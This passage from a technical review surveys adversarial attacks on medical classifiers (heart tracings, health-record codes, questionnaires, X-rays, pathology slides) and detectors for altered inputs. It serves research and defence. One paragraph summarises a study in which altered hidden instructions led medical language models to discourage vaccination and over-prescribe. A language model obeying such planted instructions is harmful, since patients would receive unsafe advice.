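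Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) also reported in *ECGadv* that most of the people they asked found a perturbation less noticeable when the attack limited its roughness than when it limited its overall size. Cardiologists labelled 48 tracings, 12 originals and three altered versions of each, and gave every altered version the same label as its original. Twelve originals is a small sample, but the result agrees with the larger test by Han's group.

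### An attack that sees only the label

Neither smoothness study shows what an attacker can do with only the classifier's final answer. Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, using a network that was about 91% accurate on the same public recordings.

The attack starts with a different tracing that already gets the wrong label. It blends this tracing with the patient's own until the label is about to change back, then submits slightly varied copies to find which way the boundary between the labels runs. It uses the model's answers to move the blend closer to the patient's tracing, then repeats the process. Every run ends with a wrong label because it starts with one, so the experiment measures how closely the altered tracing comes to resemble the original.

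| Query limit | Tracings | Median distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

The distance measures the overall size of the change, as in the original Carlini and Wagner attack, so it can't be compared with a limit on the change to each value. The researchers thought the closest examples looked practically the same as the originals, and that the typical ones at 10,000 and 15,000 queries could pass for noise unless someone compared them side by side. No cardiologist checked the examples, and the attack didn't require the changes to be smooth.

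### Why a count of changes replaces ε

Laboratory values and vital signs are still numbers that an attacker can change slightly, but a single ε can't sensibly limit the changes to all of them in their ordinary units. Raising a sodium level of 140 mmol/L by 1 means very little, while raising a potassium level of 4.5 mmol/L by 1 takes it above the normal range. Experimenters therefore have to rescale each variable or give it its own limit. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest changes that would mislead a network trained on patients' records over time, and used them to find the events and measurements to which its predictions were most sensitive.

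Diagnosis codes need a different kind of limit. A record typically lists several codes for each visit, and a model may store each possible code as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so an entry can only change by a full 1. If ε is below 1, the attacker can't make any valid change, and if ε is 1, the attacker can rewrite the entire record. It is more useful to count the entries that change, which is how *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) defines the size of a perturbation.

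This also changes how an attacker searches for alterations that work. In the heart-failure data, 20 visits contain about 85 codes. With ten possible substitutes for each code, there are 850 ways to replace one code but more than three trillion ways to replace five. An attacker can't try them all and has to work out which codes matter.

### LAVA and later attacks on records

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019), by An, Xiao and colleagues, introduced LAVA, an attack that uses two signals from inside the model to choose which entries in a patient's record to change. One is a saliency score, which estimates how strongly each entry affects the answer, and the other is the model's attention to different parts of the patient's history. LAVA combines them to change as few entries as possible and to avoid changes that would attract notice.

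The attack lowered the target models' AUPR from 0.5 to 0.08. AUPR is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, against sensitivity. A random ranking gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of patients with the condition, rather than the 0.5 it would get for AUROC. The fall is large, but it doesn't correspond directly to a loss of accuracy.

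Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, misreport that result as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%. They also ran LAVA themselves against RETAIN, a network that gives more influence to recent visits. On records from a Boston intensive care unit, LAVA reduced RETAIN's accuracy at predicting death from 81% to 43%. On a Chinese collection with 62 measurements per patient, it reduced accuracy at predicting high blood pressure from 73% to 44%. The paper doesn't state how many entries LAVA changed.

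Ye and colleagues obtained much smaller losses when they ran LAVA against RETAIN on insurance claims. LAVA succeeded on 12.3% of the patients in the heart-failure test set, 10.9% for kidney disease and 11.4% for dementia. The difference may come partly from the data, since these patients had around 40 visits each, and partly from tighter limits on the attack. In their main experiments, they allowed at most five code swaps, confined to 20 visits, and each new code had to belong to the same clinical category as the old one.

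MedAttacker, an attack on patient records, works without the model's weights but needs its score. It removes visits and codes to see how the score changes, tries up to ten substitutes for a chosen code, and learns by trial and error which combinations work. It was tested on three networks.

| Disease | Random swaps, average | MedAttacker, average | MedAttacker, range across networks |
|---|---|---|---|
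| Heart failure | 1.0% | 11.8% | 3.5% to 23.1% |
| Kidney disease | 1.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% to 21.9% |
| Dementia | 1.2% | 15.3% | 4.4% to 26.8% |

These percentages are shares of all test patients, so they equal percentage points of lost accuracy.

Against the most vulnerable network for heart failure, raising the limit from five swaps to 15 increased the attack's success rate from 23.1% to 30.5%. Keeping the limit at five but letting the attack reach 40 visits instead of 20 increased it to 31.3%. How much of the record an attacker can reach may matter as much as how many entries they can change.

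### Plausible codes and true answers

Ye and colleagues describe one patient whose heart-failure score fell from 0.70 to 0.33 after the attack swapped three codes. It replaced low back pain with a neck condition, chronic airway obstruction with a form of chronic bronchitis, and alcohol abuse with a related alcohol code. Each new code looks reasonable by itself. But the patient's next two visits still listed the original alcohol code, and the category rule doesn't check whether a change fits the rest of the history. *SurvAttack* (2024) chooses its changes using a medical ontology, a structured map of how conditions relate. It attacks survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death.

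Altering a patient record can change the correct answer, even if the altered record is perfectly consistent, because it then describes a somewhat different patient. Faint changes to an image mostly avoid this problem, since an X-ray with slightly altered brightness still shows the same tumour. Swapping back pain for neck pain in a record should hardly affect the risk of heart failure, so if the score drops sharply, the model is at fault. But if someone changes a patient's age from 45 to 75, the model is right to predict a higher risk of death, even though the record is false. A success rate that counts both cases includes correct responses to false data as well as model errors.

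In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) tested attacks on a system that chooses up to eight questions, each based on the answers so far, and then predicts whether the person has a high risk of dying within four years. An altered answer can therefore also change which questions come next. Liu trained the system on a US health survey and attacked it with full knowledge of its weights, using 1,000 people it had classified correctly.

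Liu wrote 247 rules to keep the altered answers believable. The rules fall into five groups: limits on bodily measurements, correlations between answers, conditional rules, consistency over time and demographic validity. For example, a man can't be pregnant, and someone with chronic obstructive lung disease must have smoked or had an occupational exposure. When answers in an altered questionnaire broke a rule, a program changed those answers to the nearest permitted values.

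With the rules in force, average success ranged from 33% for FGSM to 65% for AutoAttack. Each average covers seven values of ε, from 0.1 to 2.0, on a scale where every answer runs from −1 to 1. An ε of 2.0 lets any answer become any other, and Liu concedes that clinicians would probably notice changes that large. The results at an ε of 0.1, which is about three years of age or 1.5 points of body mass index, are more informative, and there success ranged from 18% to 37%.

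Even these results are uncertain, because many of the survey answers are yes or no. Moving "no" from −1 to −0.9 gives a value that matches neither answer, and the published steps of the attack don't include rounding it to a valid one. The rules may also have restricted the attacks less than their number suggests, because several of Liu's examples concern blood glucose or blood pressure, and neither is among the 50 survey items the system used. The claim that 97.6% of altered samples were clinically plausible is based on the share of combinations of attack and ε that passed an initial check (41 of 42), not the share of altered questionnaires. Liu also reports no success rates without the rules, so the experiment can't show how much the rules hindered the attacks.

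### How the losses compare with those for images

The measures allow a rough comparison among attacks that used the model's weights. The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that the attack changed. Watson and Al Moubayed's results in that column are based on the assumption that the attack didn't turn any wrong answers into right ones.

| Input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers changed |
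|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, PGD (Watson and Al Moubayed) | 82% | 0% | 100% |
| Heart tracing, smoothed PGD (Han and colleagues) | 88% | About 23% | 74% |
| Intensive-care record, LAVA (Watson and Al Moubayed) | 81% | 43% | 47% |
| Basic examinations and tests, LAVA (Watson and Al Moubayed) | 73% | 44% | 40% |
| Questionnaire, ε = 0.1 (Liu) | 89% | Not comparable; only correct cases attacked | 18% to 37% |

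The order is consistent with attackers doing less damage when they can make fewer changes, but it doesn't prove it. There is no common scale for comparing a change in grey level with a change in diagnosis code, and a looser limit in any row would raise its figure. Watson and Al Moubayed attacked both images and records, but they let PGD run on each X-ray until the model's answer changed, which guaranteed the 0%.

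Liu concludes the opposite, that models for tabular data are more vulnerable than image classifiers. He compares his averages with success rates of 15% to 25% that he attributes to Finlayson and colleagues, but their white-box attacks with PGD left no correct answers.

### Clinical text

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, so an attacker who knows the weights can compute how small changes to those numbers would affect the model's answer. But the changed numbers usually don't correspond to a real word, so the attacker has to find one that has a similar effect and preserves the meaning of the text. Deleting "no" from "no sign of pneumonia" changes only one word, but a classifier that then reports pneumonia has read the new sentence correctly.

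The search closely resembles the one for diagnosis codes. Ye and colleagues applied several attacks designed for text to patient records, treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. The best attack changed between 10.5% and 14.9% of answers on average, not far below MedAttacker. This suggests the methods carry over between the two kinds of data, but it doesn't show how a classifier would respond to altered clinical notes.

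Direct evidence is scarce, and the loss that Soberano and Condes report for a clinical language model is unreliable. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes experiments with 1,200 real patient notes and three commercial language models. In the experiments that do not change the models' weights, the attacker alters the hidden instructions that a third-party service adds before passing a user's question to the model. The aims were to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, increase prescriptions of ibuprofen and recommend long lists of unnecessary tests.

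Altered instructions are part of the model's input, so this counts as an evasion attack in the broad sense. But an openly malicious instruction tests whether the model follows instructions, much as a false age tests whether a risk score responds to age. To measure fragility, researchers would need to change a few words in the notes themselves, have clinicians confirm that the meaning is the same, and count how often the classifier's answer changes.

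## Why do some medical classifiers lose more accuracy than others?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested five chest X-ray classifiers that were all 96% to 97% accurate on unaltered films. Under the same attack, one got 88% of the films right and another got 0.4%. Researchers have blamed such differences on the type of image, its size, how alike the healthy and diseased cases look, and the design of the network. There is fairly good evidence that medical classifiers are more fragile than classifiers of everyday photographs, though nobody has measured the gap well. There is weaker evidence that some network designs are safer than others, because the published rankings come from attacks of very different strengths.

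### Medical images and everyday photographs

Ma and colleagues claimed that medical classifiers fail at much smaller perturbations than classifiers of natural images (everyday photographs). They trained a ResNet-50 for each of five tasks, starting from ImageNet weights, and attacked each model with full knowledge of its weights. Three tasks were the two-class tasks from Finlayson's experiment: retinopathy, collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma. The fourth added masses to the chest X-ray task, and the fifth added nodules as well.

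| Task | Classes | Training images | Accuracy, unaltered | FGSM, ε = 1/255 | PGD, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 2 | 75,397 | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Skin | 2 | 18,438 | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 2 | 53,219 | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray | 3 | 54,769 | 90.0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray | 4 | 57,059 | 84.3% | 0.7% | 0% |

On chest X-rays, a PGD perturbation of only 0.3/255 was enough to bring accuracy below 1%, whatever the number of classes. Ma's group wrote that attacks on natural images often need more than 8/255.

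That comparison mixes two kinds of attack. The 8/255 comes from another paper's targeted attacks, while Ma's attacks were untargeted. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and making a model label a photograph of a dog as a chosen class, such as a teapot, is much harder than making it label the dog as a different breed. An untargeted attack on the natural images would probably have needed a much smaller ε.

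Ma's group controlled image size in the comparison with ImageNet by using 224 by 224 pixels for both kinds of image. They also varied the number of classes on chest X-rays. With a perturbation of 0.3/255, FGSM left 16% accuracy with two classes, 10% with three and 3% with four, so having few classes doesn't seem to make medical classifiers fragile. They didn't control the amount of training data, and ImageNet has over a million photographs, many times more than any of the medical collections.

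The two-class chest X-ray classifier is also a poor example of a working model, because its AUROC was only 0.61 before any attack. Its accuracy was still 94%, perhaps because one answer was much more common than the other.

### How far the internal features move

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, compared medical and natural images by how far an attack could shift a network's internal features, rather than by how many wrong answers it caused. They wanted to know why simple detectors catch most attacks on medical images, and suspected that the attacks push these features unusually far from their normal values. Their attack altered each image to make the average feature in a chosen layer of a ResNet-50 as high or as low as possible, instead of raising the loss. They ran it for ten steps with a limit of 1/256 on retinal photographs,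 chest X-rays, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

The medical features changed by a larger proportion than the natural ones. This is better evidence than Ma's comparison, because the architecture, the attack and its limit were the same, and the attacker's aim didn't depend on the number of classes. But the medical collections held only 3,663 and 5,863 images, so the amount of training data still differed greatly. Measuring change as a proportion may also exaggerate the difference. Ma and colleagues had noticed that medical images activate only a small part of the network's internal maps, and if a feature's average starts near zero, even a small change is a large proportion of it.

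Yao's group also reported that a targeted attack needed an ε of about 0.5/256 to succeed on 95% of chest X-rays and about 8/256 on CIFAR-10, a sixteenfold gap. Image size could explain much of this gap. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and each chest X-ray had 196,608, or 64 times as many. In the logistic classifier described earlier, an image with 64 times as many values needs 1/64 of the ε if the average weight stays the same. If the weights shrink so that the square root of the sum of their squares stays constant, it needs 1/8 of the ε.

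Some direct evidence suggests that larger inputs are easier to attack. Yao's group found that three-dimensional CT scans of the brain were easier to attack than flat images, at limits between 0.01/256 and 0.2/256. The scans also involved a different network and task, so that result could have several causes. When the group then halved the scans' resolution in each direction, leaving an eighth as many values, the classifier became much harder to attack. Shrinking scans as a defence would also remove detail that a doctor may need.

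### Close cases with different labels

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, controlled most of the factors that the other two studies did not. They trained the same six convolutional networks on each of seven collections of X-ray, CT and MRI images and four collections of everyday photographs and digits. Every task had two classes, every image was 224 by 224 pixels, and the training sets in both groups ranged from 500 to 1,750 images. The medical classifiers were still substantially more vulnerable to attack.

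(The control for size is imperfect. Enlarging a handwritten digit or a CIFAR-10 photograph to 224 by 224 pixels adds pixels but no detail. The training sets were also far smaller than a developer would normally use for a clinical product.)

Konz and Mazurowski link the difference to a property they call label sharpness, which measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels. They estimate it from 1,000 sampled images as

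K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

where the labels y are 0 or 1 and ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ is the overall distance between two images. Pairs with the same label contribute nothing, so K is 1 divided by the distance between the closest two images with different labels. It was typically about 0.00025 for the medical collections and 0.0001 for the natural ones. The closest such pair was therefore about two and a half times closer together in medicine.

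Robustness was lower in collections with higher label sharpness, meaning that similar images more often had different labels. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan from healthy to cancer but leaves nearly all of the image unchanged, while a photograph of a cat differs from one of a lorry almost everywhere. To get both breast scans right, a classifier's score must change steeply between two nearly identical images. Hasan and colleagues also cite a suggestion that medical images are fragile because they are highly standardised and their foreground and background overlap.

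The result is a correlation across eleven collections, and the mathematics applies only to distances between real images, whereas an adversarial example is usually an image that no scanner would produce. Still, if label sharpness is the cause, a classifier's fragility doesn't depend on whether its task is medical. A classifier that distinguished two similar species of moth might be just as fragile, and one for a medical task with obvious differences might be fairly safe. Label sharpness could also help explain why Ma's chest X-ray classifiers got worse with more classes, since a mass is much like a large nodule.

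### Texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that medical images contain fine biological texture, which makes the network respond to large areas that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Their evidence was saliency maps, which mark the pixels where the loss has the steepest slopes. On several medical images the steep areas were much larger than on natural ones, so an attacker has more sensitive pixels to change. But a saliency map is made from the same gradients that the attack uses, so it shows that the slopes are large over a wide area, and texture is only one possible reason for that. Ma's group called texture a partial answer, because natural images can have complex textures too.

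They put more weight on the second explanation, that networks designed for a thousand kinds of everyday object are too large for simple medical tasks. They think an oversized network fits the training images in a way that makes the loss rise very steeply around each one. They plotted the loss around individual images while changing them by up to 8/255 in each of two attack directions. It rose sharply around the medical images and stayed nearly flat around the natural ones. The plots support a steep loss, but they don't show that network size caused it, and label sharpness would predict the same steepness.

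Testing the explanation requires comparing different networks on the same task. Rodriguez and colleagues did this with a five-layer convolutional network and four ResNets, whose names give their number of layers. The table shows accuracy under PGD. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces cross-sectional images of the retina. The values of ε are probably in grey levels.

| Images | Five layers | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
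|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin, ε = 0.1 | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal OCT, ε = 2 | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

All the networks were between 95% and 97.5% accurate on unaltered images, so differences in initial accuracy don't explain why some lost more accuracy under attack. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that anyone who can't defend a classifier choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

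The advice is reasonable, but the results only partly fit the theory. Accuracy under attack hardly changes between 20 and 50 layers on skin and OCT images. The big gap is between the five-layer network and all the ResNets, which also differ from it in design. Depth also isn't the same as size, since a few wide layers can hold more weights than many narrow ones. For each task, the researchers chose the ε that separated the networks most, so the table shows the differences at their largest.

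Training the ResNets on adversarial examples changed the order. ResNet-8 was still the most robust on chest X-rays, with 82% against 61% for ResNet-50 at ε = 10, but ResNet-50 led on OCT scans at ε = 4, with 68% against 47%. In both cases, the more robust network was also more accurate on unaltered images. Network size may therefore matter mainly when developers don't train on adversarial examples.

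### Convolutional networks and vision transformers in pathology

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) argued that the choice between a convolutional network and a vision transformer matters most. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. A second task was to distinguish two types of stomach cancer, with 191 patients for training and 249 for testing. The networks scored small squares of each slide, called tiles, and the researchers averaged the scores. They repeated every experiment five times.

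They report AUROC instead of accuracy. The table gives the averages under PGD.

| Task and network | Unaltered | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, ResNet with adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer with adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
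| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet with adversarial training | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer with adversarial training | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

Without adversarial training, the transformer had an AUROC of 0.768 on unaltered stomach slides, and its AUROC fell significantly less than the ResNet's at all three attack strengths (ε). On kidney slides, the difference was significant at the two larger strengths (p = 0.04 and 0.01) and borderline at the smallest (p = 0.06).

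The researchers then ran other attacks on 450 kidney tiles. As ε increased, AutoAttack succeeded on 13.6%, 33.1% and 48.7% of them against the ResNet, and on 2.0%, 6.4% and 13.3% against the transformer. The attacker therefore needed about six times the ε to succeed as often against the transformer. That is a useful margin, but the two models' success rates at the same ε differ by less than a factor of ten, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that transformers are "orders of magnitude more robust".

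These rates also look low for networks without a defence. At ε = 0.1 (about 25 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1), AutoAttack succeeded on only 54.9% of tiles against the ResNet and 55.8% against the transformer. The Square attack gave the same two figures. The most likely reason is that each network classified only that share of tiles correctly before the attacks, and both attacks changed all of those answers. If so, AutoAttack at ε = 0.0015 changed 89% of the ResNet's correct answers and 24% of the transformer's.

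The three small values of ε are a bigger problem for anyone choosing a network. The largest, 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than four tenths of a grey level, so the transformer's advantage is well established only for changes too small for an 8-bit file to store. The main results include no values between 0.0015 and 0.1, a range that contains the budgets of one to eight grey levels that many other studies use.

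Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to how it represents tissue. Tiles of the same cancer type lay closer together in its internal features than in the ResNet's, and different types lay further apart, so an attack had to push a tile further to reach the wrong group. Under attack, the ResNet's attention spread to irrelevant parts of the tile, while the transformer's hardly moved. The transformer also had smaller gradients. The researchers suggest that a transformer learns less about fine lines and edges because it cuts the image into squares, and so reacts less to fine noise. But smaller gradients and stable features are part of what robustness means, so these observations describe the advantage more than they explain it.

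The group ruled out the explanation that the transformer did better because it was larger or had seen more images in pretraining. They tested BiT, a convolutional network similar to ResNet-50 but with more weights and more pretraining. At ε = 0.0015, AutoAttack succeeded on 56.9% of tiles against BiT, a higher rate than against the ResNet.

Adversarial training made more difference than architecture. On kidney slides at the largest ε, the adversarially trained ResNet scored 0.932, compared with 0.906 for the adversarially trained transformer and 0.827 for the ordinary transformer. On stomach slides, the adversarially trained transformer was ahead at the two larger values of ε. The comparison favoured the defence because the researchers trained the ResNet with the same attack, at the same maximum ε, that they used in the test.

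They also tried dual batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using averages from its training images, and the dual version keeps separate averages for real and adversarial images. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that the dual version was necessary for the best results in its experiments, which were mostly on X-rays. In pathology, it protected the ResNet well, but no better than ordinary adversarial training.

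### A 2025 ranking for skin images

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, ranked five convolutional networks that distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. One of them, ConvNeXt, borrows design ideas from transformers. The test set had 660 photographs, and ε was 4/255. The table gives each network's accuracy. "AutoAttack subset" means Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square, the two of AutoAttack's four attacks that the researchers list.

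| Network | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, AutoAttack subset | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, FGSM | Adversarial training, AutoAttack subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 12.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 0.3% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 0% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 7.4% |
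| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 0% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% |

Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's design makes it easier to defend, and that networks built for speed, such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, are dangerously hard to defend.

Three of the adversarially trained networks, however, were more accurate on images altered by FGSM than on the originals. EfficientNet-B2's accuracy rose from 46.5% to 80.8%. An effective attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged. The networks may have learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, which the attack computes using that label. Their batch normalisation may also have adapted to adversarial images, which is the problem dual batch normalisation is meant to solve.

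After adversarial training, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 had AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.39 on unaltered photographs, worse than chance. The ranking may therefore compare one successful training run with several failed ones. The researchers trained each of the five networks only once, all with the same settings, which may have suited ConvNeXt better than the others.

### Do the rankings agree?

ResNet-50 is the only network tested in both the pathology and skin studies, and in both it did worse than a design based at least partly on transformers. This agreement is weak because the design in the skin study was ConvNeXt, which is still a convolutional network, and that study included no vision transformer.

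Other results suggest that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks, and may be less so. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a vision transformer was the most accurate network on unaltered skin images but did worse under attack than ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. Adversarial training raised the transformer's accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 90.0%. Hasan's two transformers for malaria fell to 0% accuracy under PGD, as did the small convolutional network tested with them. Curl and colleagues also measured higher transfer rates for transformers than for convolutional networks, though these rates are an unreliable measure of the attacks' effect.

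Differences in attack strength could explain much of the disagreement. The largest of the three small ε values in the pathology study was about a tenth of the 4/255 used in the skin study. At the smaller size, a network that needs six times the ε to be fooled keeps most of its correct answers. At 4/255, four of the five ordinarily trained skin classifiers had almost no correct answers left, so the test could hardly rank them. The skin study's attack was strong enough to show that these four had failed, but it was less conclusive for the adversarially trained networks, because the two attacks left out of AutoAttack might have lowered their accuracy further.

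Training may matter as much as design. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment on everyday photographs in which Bai and colleagues compared a transformer with a ResNet-50 of similar size. They used the same training methods for both, including the heavy image augmentation usual for transformers, and the two were equally robust to PGD and AutoAttack. Some of the transformer's lead in pathology could also come from its training.

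## Can altered inputs be detected, and why do some stay below the alarm threshold?

Detectors can pick out most altered medical images when the attacker hasn't tried to evade them, but they do much worse when the attacker has. Even a good detector would raise far more false alarms than true ones in a hospital, because altered images are likely to be very rare.

### Measuring how unusual an image is

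An altered X-ray may look normal to a person but produce unusual features, the numbers from which the network's last layer computes its answer. Many detectors compare an image's features with those of unaltered images.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed doing this with kernel density, which measures how closely genuine images crowd around the new one. If the classifier calls a film healthy, the detector compares it with the healthy films in the training set:

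KD(x) = (1/N) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

Here φ(x) is the new image's list of features, the xᵢ are the N training images with the label that the classifier gave the new image, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two lists. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the density falls with distance. With σ = 1, an image at a distance of 0.5 from every training image has a density of 0.78, and an image at a distance of 2 has a density of 0.018. The suspicion score is minus the natural logarithm of the density, so these images score 0.25 and 4.

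Kernel density can miss an altered image that ends up close to genuine images of the wrong class, so Feinman's group added a second measure. They ran the classifier 50 times with some of its units randomly switched off and recorded how much the answers varied. Using both measures on handwritten digits, they got an AUROC of 0.926, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. They included noisy digits among the unaltered images, so the detector had to separate tampering from ordinary noise.

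Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples them. LID estimates the exponent, which is 1 for the line and 2 for the sheet, from the distances r₁ to rₙ to the n nearest genuine images:

LID(x) = −[ (1/n) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₙ) ]⁻¹

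An image whose four nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 3.5. If the distances are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the LID is about 23. An image that lies outside the group of genuine images tends to resemble the second case, because its nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

### How the alarm threshold sets the false alarm rate

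A hospital can choose an alarm threshold without having seen any attack. It scores 10,000 genuine images, sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the hundredth highest. The detector then flags 1% of genuine images, provided that future ones resemble those 10,000. (Some papers use the density itself, in which case the detector flags an image when its density is too low, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.)

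In a hospital, a new scanner or a rare disease can produce unusual features, just as an altered input can. Yao and colleagues pasted artificial "lesions" into clean retinal photographs and chest X-rays and measured how unusual the features became. Their outlier score separated the pasted images from the clean ones with an AUROC between 0.85 and nearly 1, although the lesions changed the classifier's answer in at most 10% of cases. Such a detector may therefore flag a genuine image from a patient with an uncommon condition.

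The threshold fixes the false alarm rate, but the share of altered images that the detector catches depends on the attack. An AUROC alone doesn't give this share. If the scores of genuine and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches only about 72% of altered images at a false alarm rate of 1%. Catching 98% would take an AUROC of about 0.999.

### Detection on three kinds of medical image

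Ma and colleagues tested four detectors on their two-class classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions. They attacked images the classifiers had labelled correctly, with full knowledge of the classifiers' weights, using FGSM, two iterated versions of it (one of them PGD), and Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. They trained the detectors on about 80% of the images and tested them on the rest: 2,129 retinal photographs, 1,677 chest X-rays and 107 skin images.

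The first detector used kernel density and the second used LID. The third was a random forest trained directly on the features, and the fourth used a coarsened version of them. The table gives the AUROC for FGSM and PGD.

| Detector | Retina, FGSM | Retina, PGD | Chest X-ray, FGSM | Chest X-ray, PGD | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
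| LID | 0.942 | 0.995 | 0.784 | 0.952 | 0.648 | 0.927 |
| Features, random forest | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Coarsened features | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.865 | 0.955 |

Ma's headline AUROC of over 0.98 against every attack is for the random forest. Kernel density did slightly better, with more than 0.99 throughout. LID and the coarsened features did clearly worse, and both detected the single-step FGSM less well than PGD. FGSM may disturb the features less. On skin images, FGSM also fooled the classifier less often, so if the test included failed attacks, some of the altered images would have been nearly harmless.

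Ma's group also trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the other three, and got an AUROC of 1.000 every time. This is limited evidence that a detector can recognise attacks it has never seen, because the group trained and tested on the same images, changing only the attack. The detector had presumably already seen the genuine version of every image. All four attacks also follow gradients that push towards the same wrong answer, so success against three of them is little evidence that the detector would catch an attack with a different aim.

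Ma and colleagues note that the same detectors often score below 0.80 on everyday photographs attacked with FGSM or its iterated version. They think attacks on medical images are easier to detect because these images activate very little of the network's internal maps, so activity elsewhere stands out. In their examples, attacks on medical images moved the classifier's attention from the lesion to irrelevant tissue, while an attack on a photograph of a cat moved it only from the ear to the face.

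### Why ordinary attacks stand out

Yao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why different attacks disturb the features in similar ways. In a two-class network, the last layer multiplies each feature zᵢ by one weight for "healthy" and another for "disease", then adds up the results for each class. Suppose the attacker wants a diseased film to come out as healthy. If L is the cross-entropy loss for the answer "healthy", which the attacker tries to lower, its slope for each feature is

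∂L/∂zᵢ = (1 − p) · (wᵢ,disease − wᵢ,healthy)

where p is the probability that the classifier currently gives to "healthy". The factor (1 − p) is always positive. It shrinks as the attack succeeds, but it is the same for every feature. The difference between the two weights never changes, because the attacker leaves the weights alone. A feature that counts more towards "healthy" therefore gets pushed up at every step, and a feature that counts more towards "disease" gets pushed down.

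The last layer is in effect the logistic classifier from the earlier worked example, with features in place of pixels. The attacker can change only the pixels, so the features needn't follow these slopes exactly. Yao's group measured the feature changes and found them similar from step to step and across attacks. With more than two classes, the direction is fixed only for features whose weight for the attacker's chosen class is at least as large as their weight for every other class.

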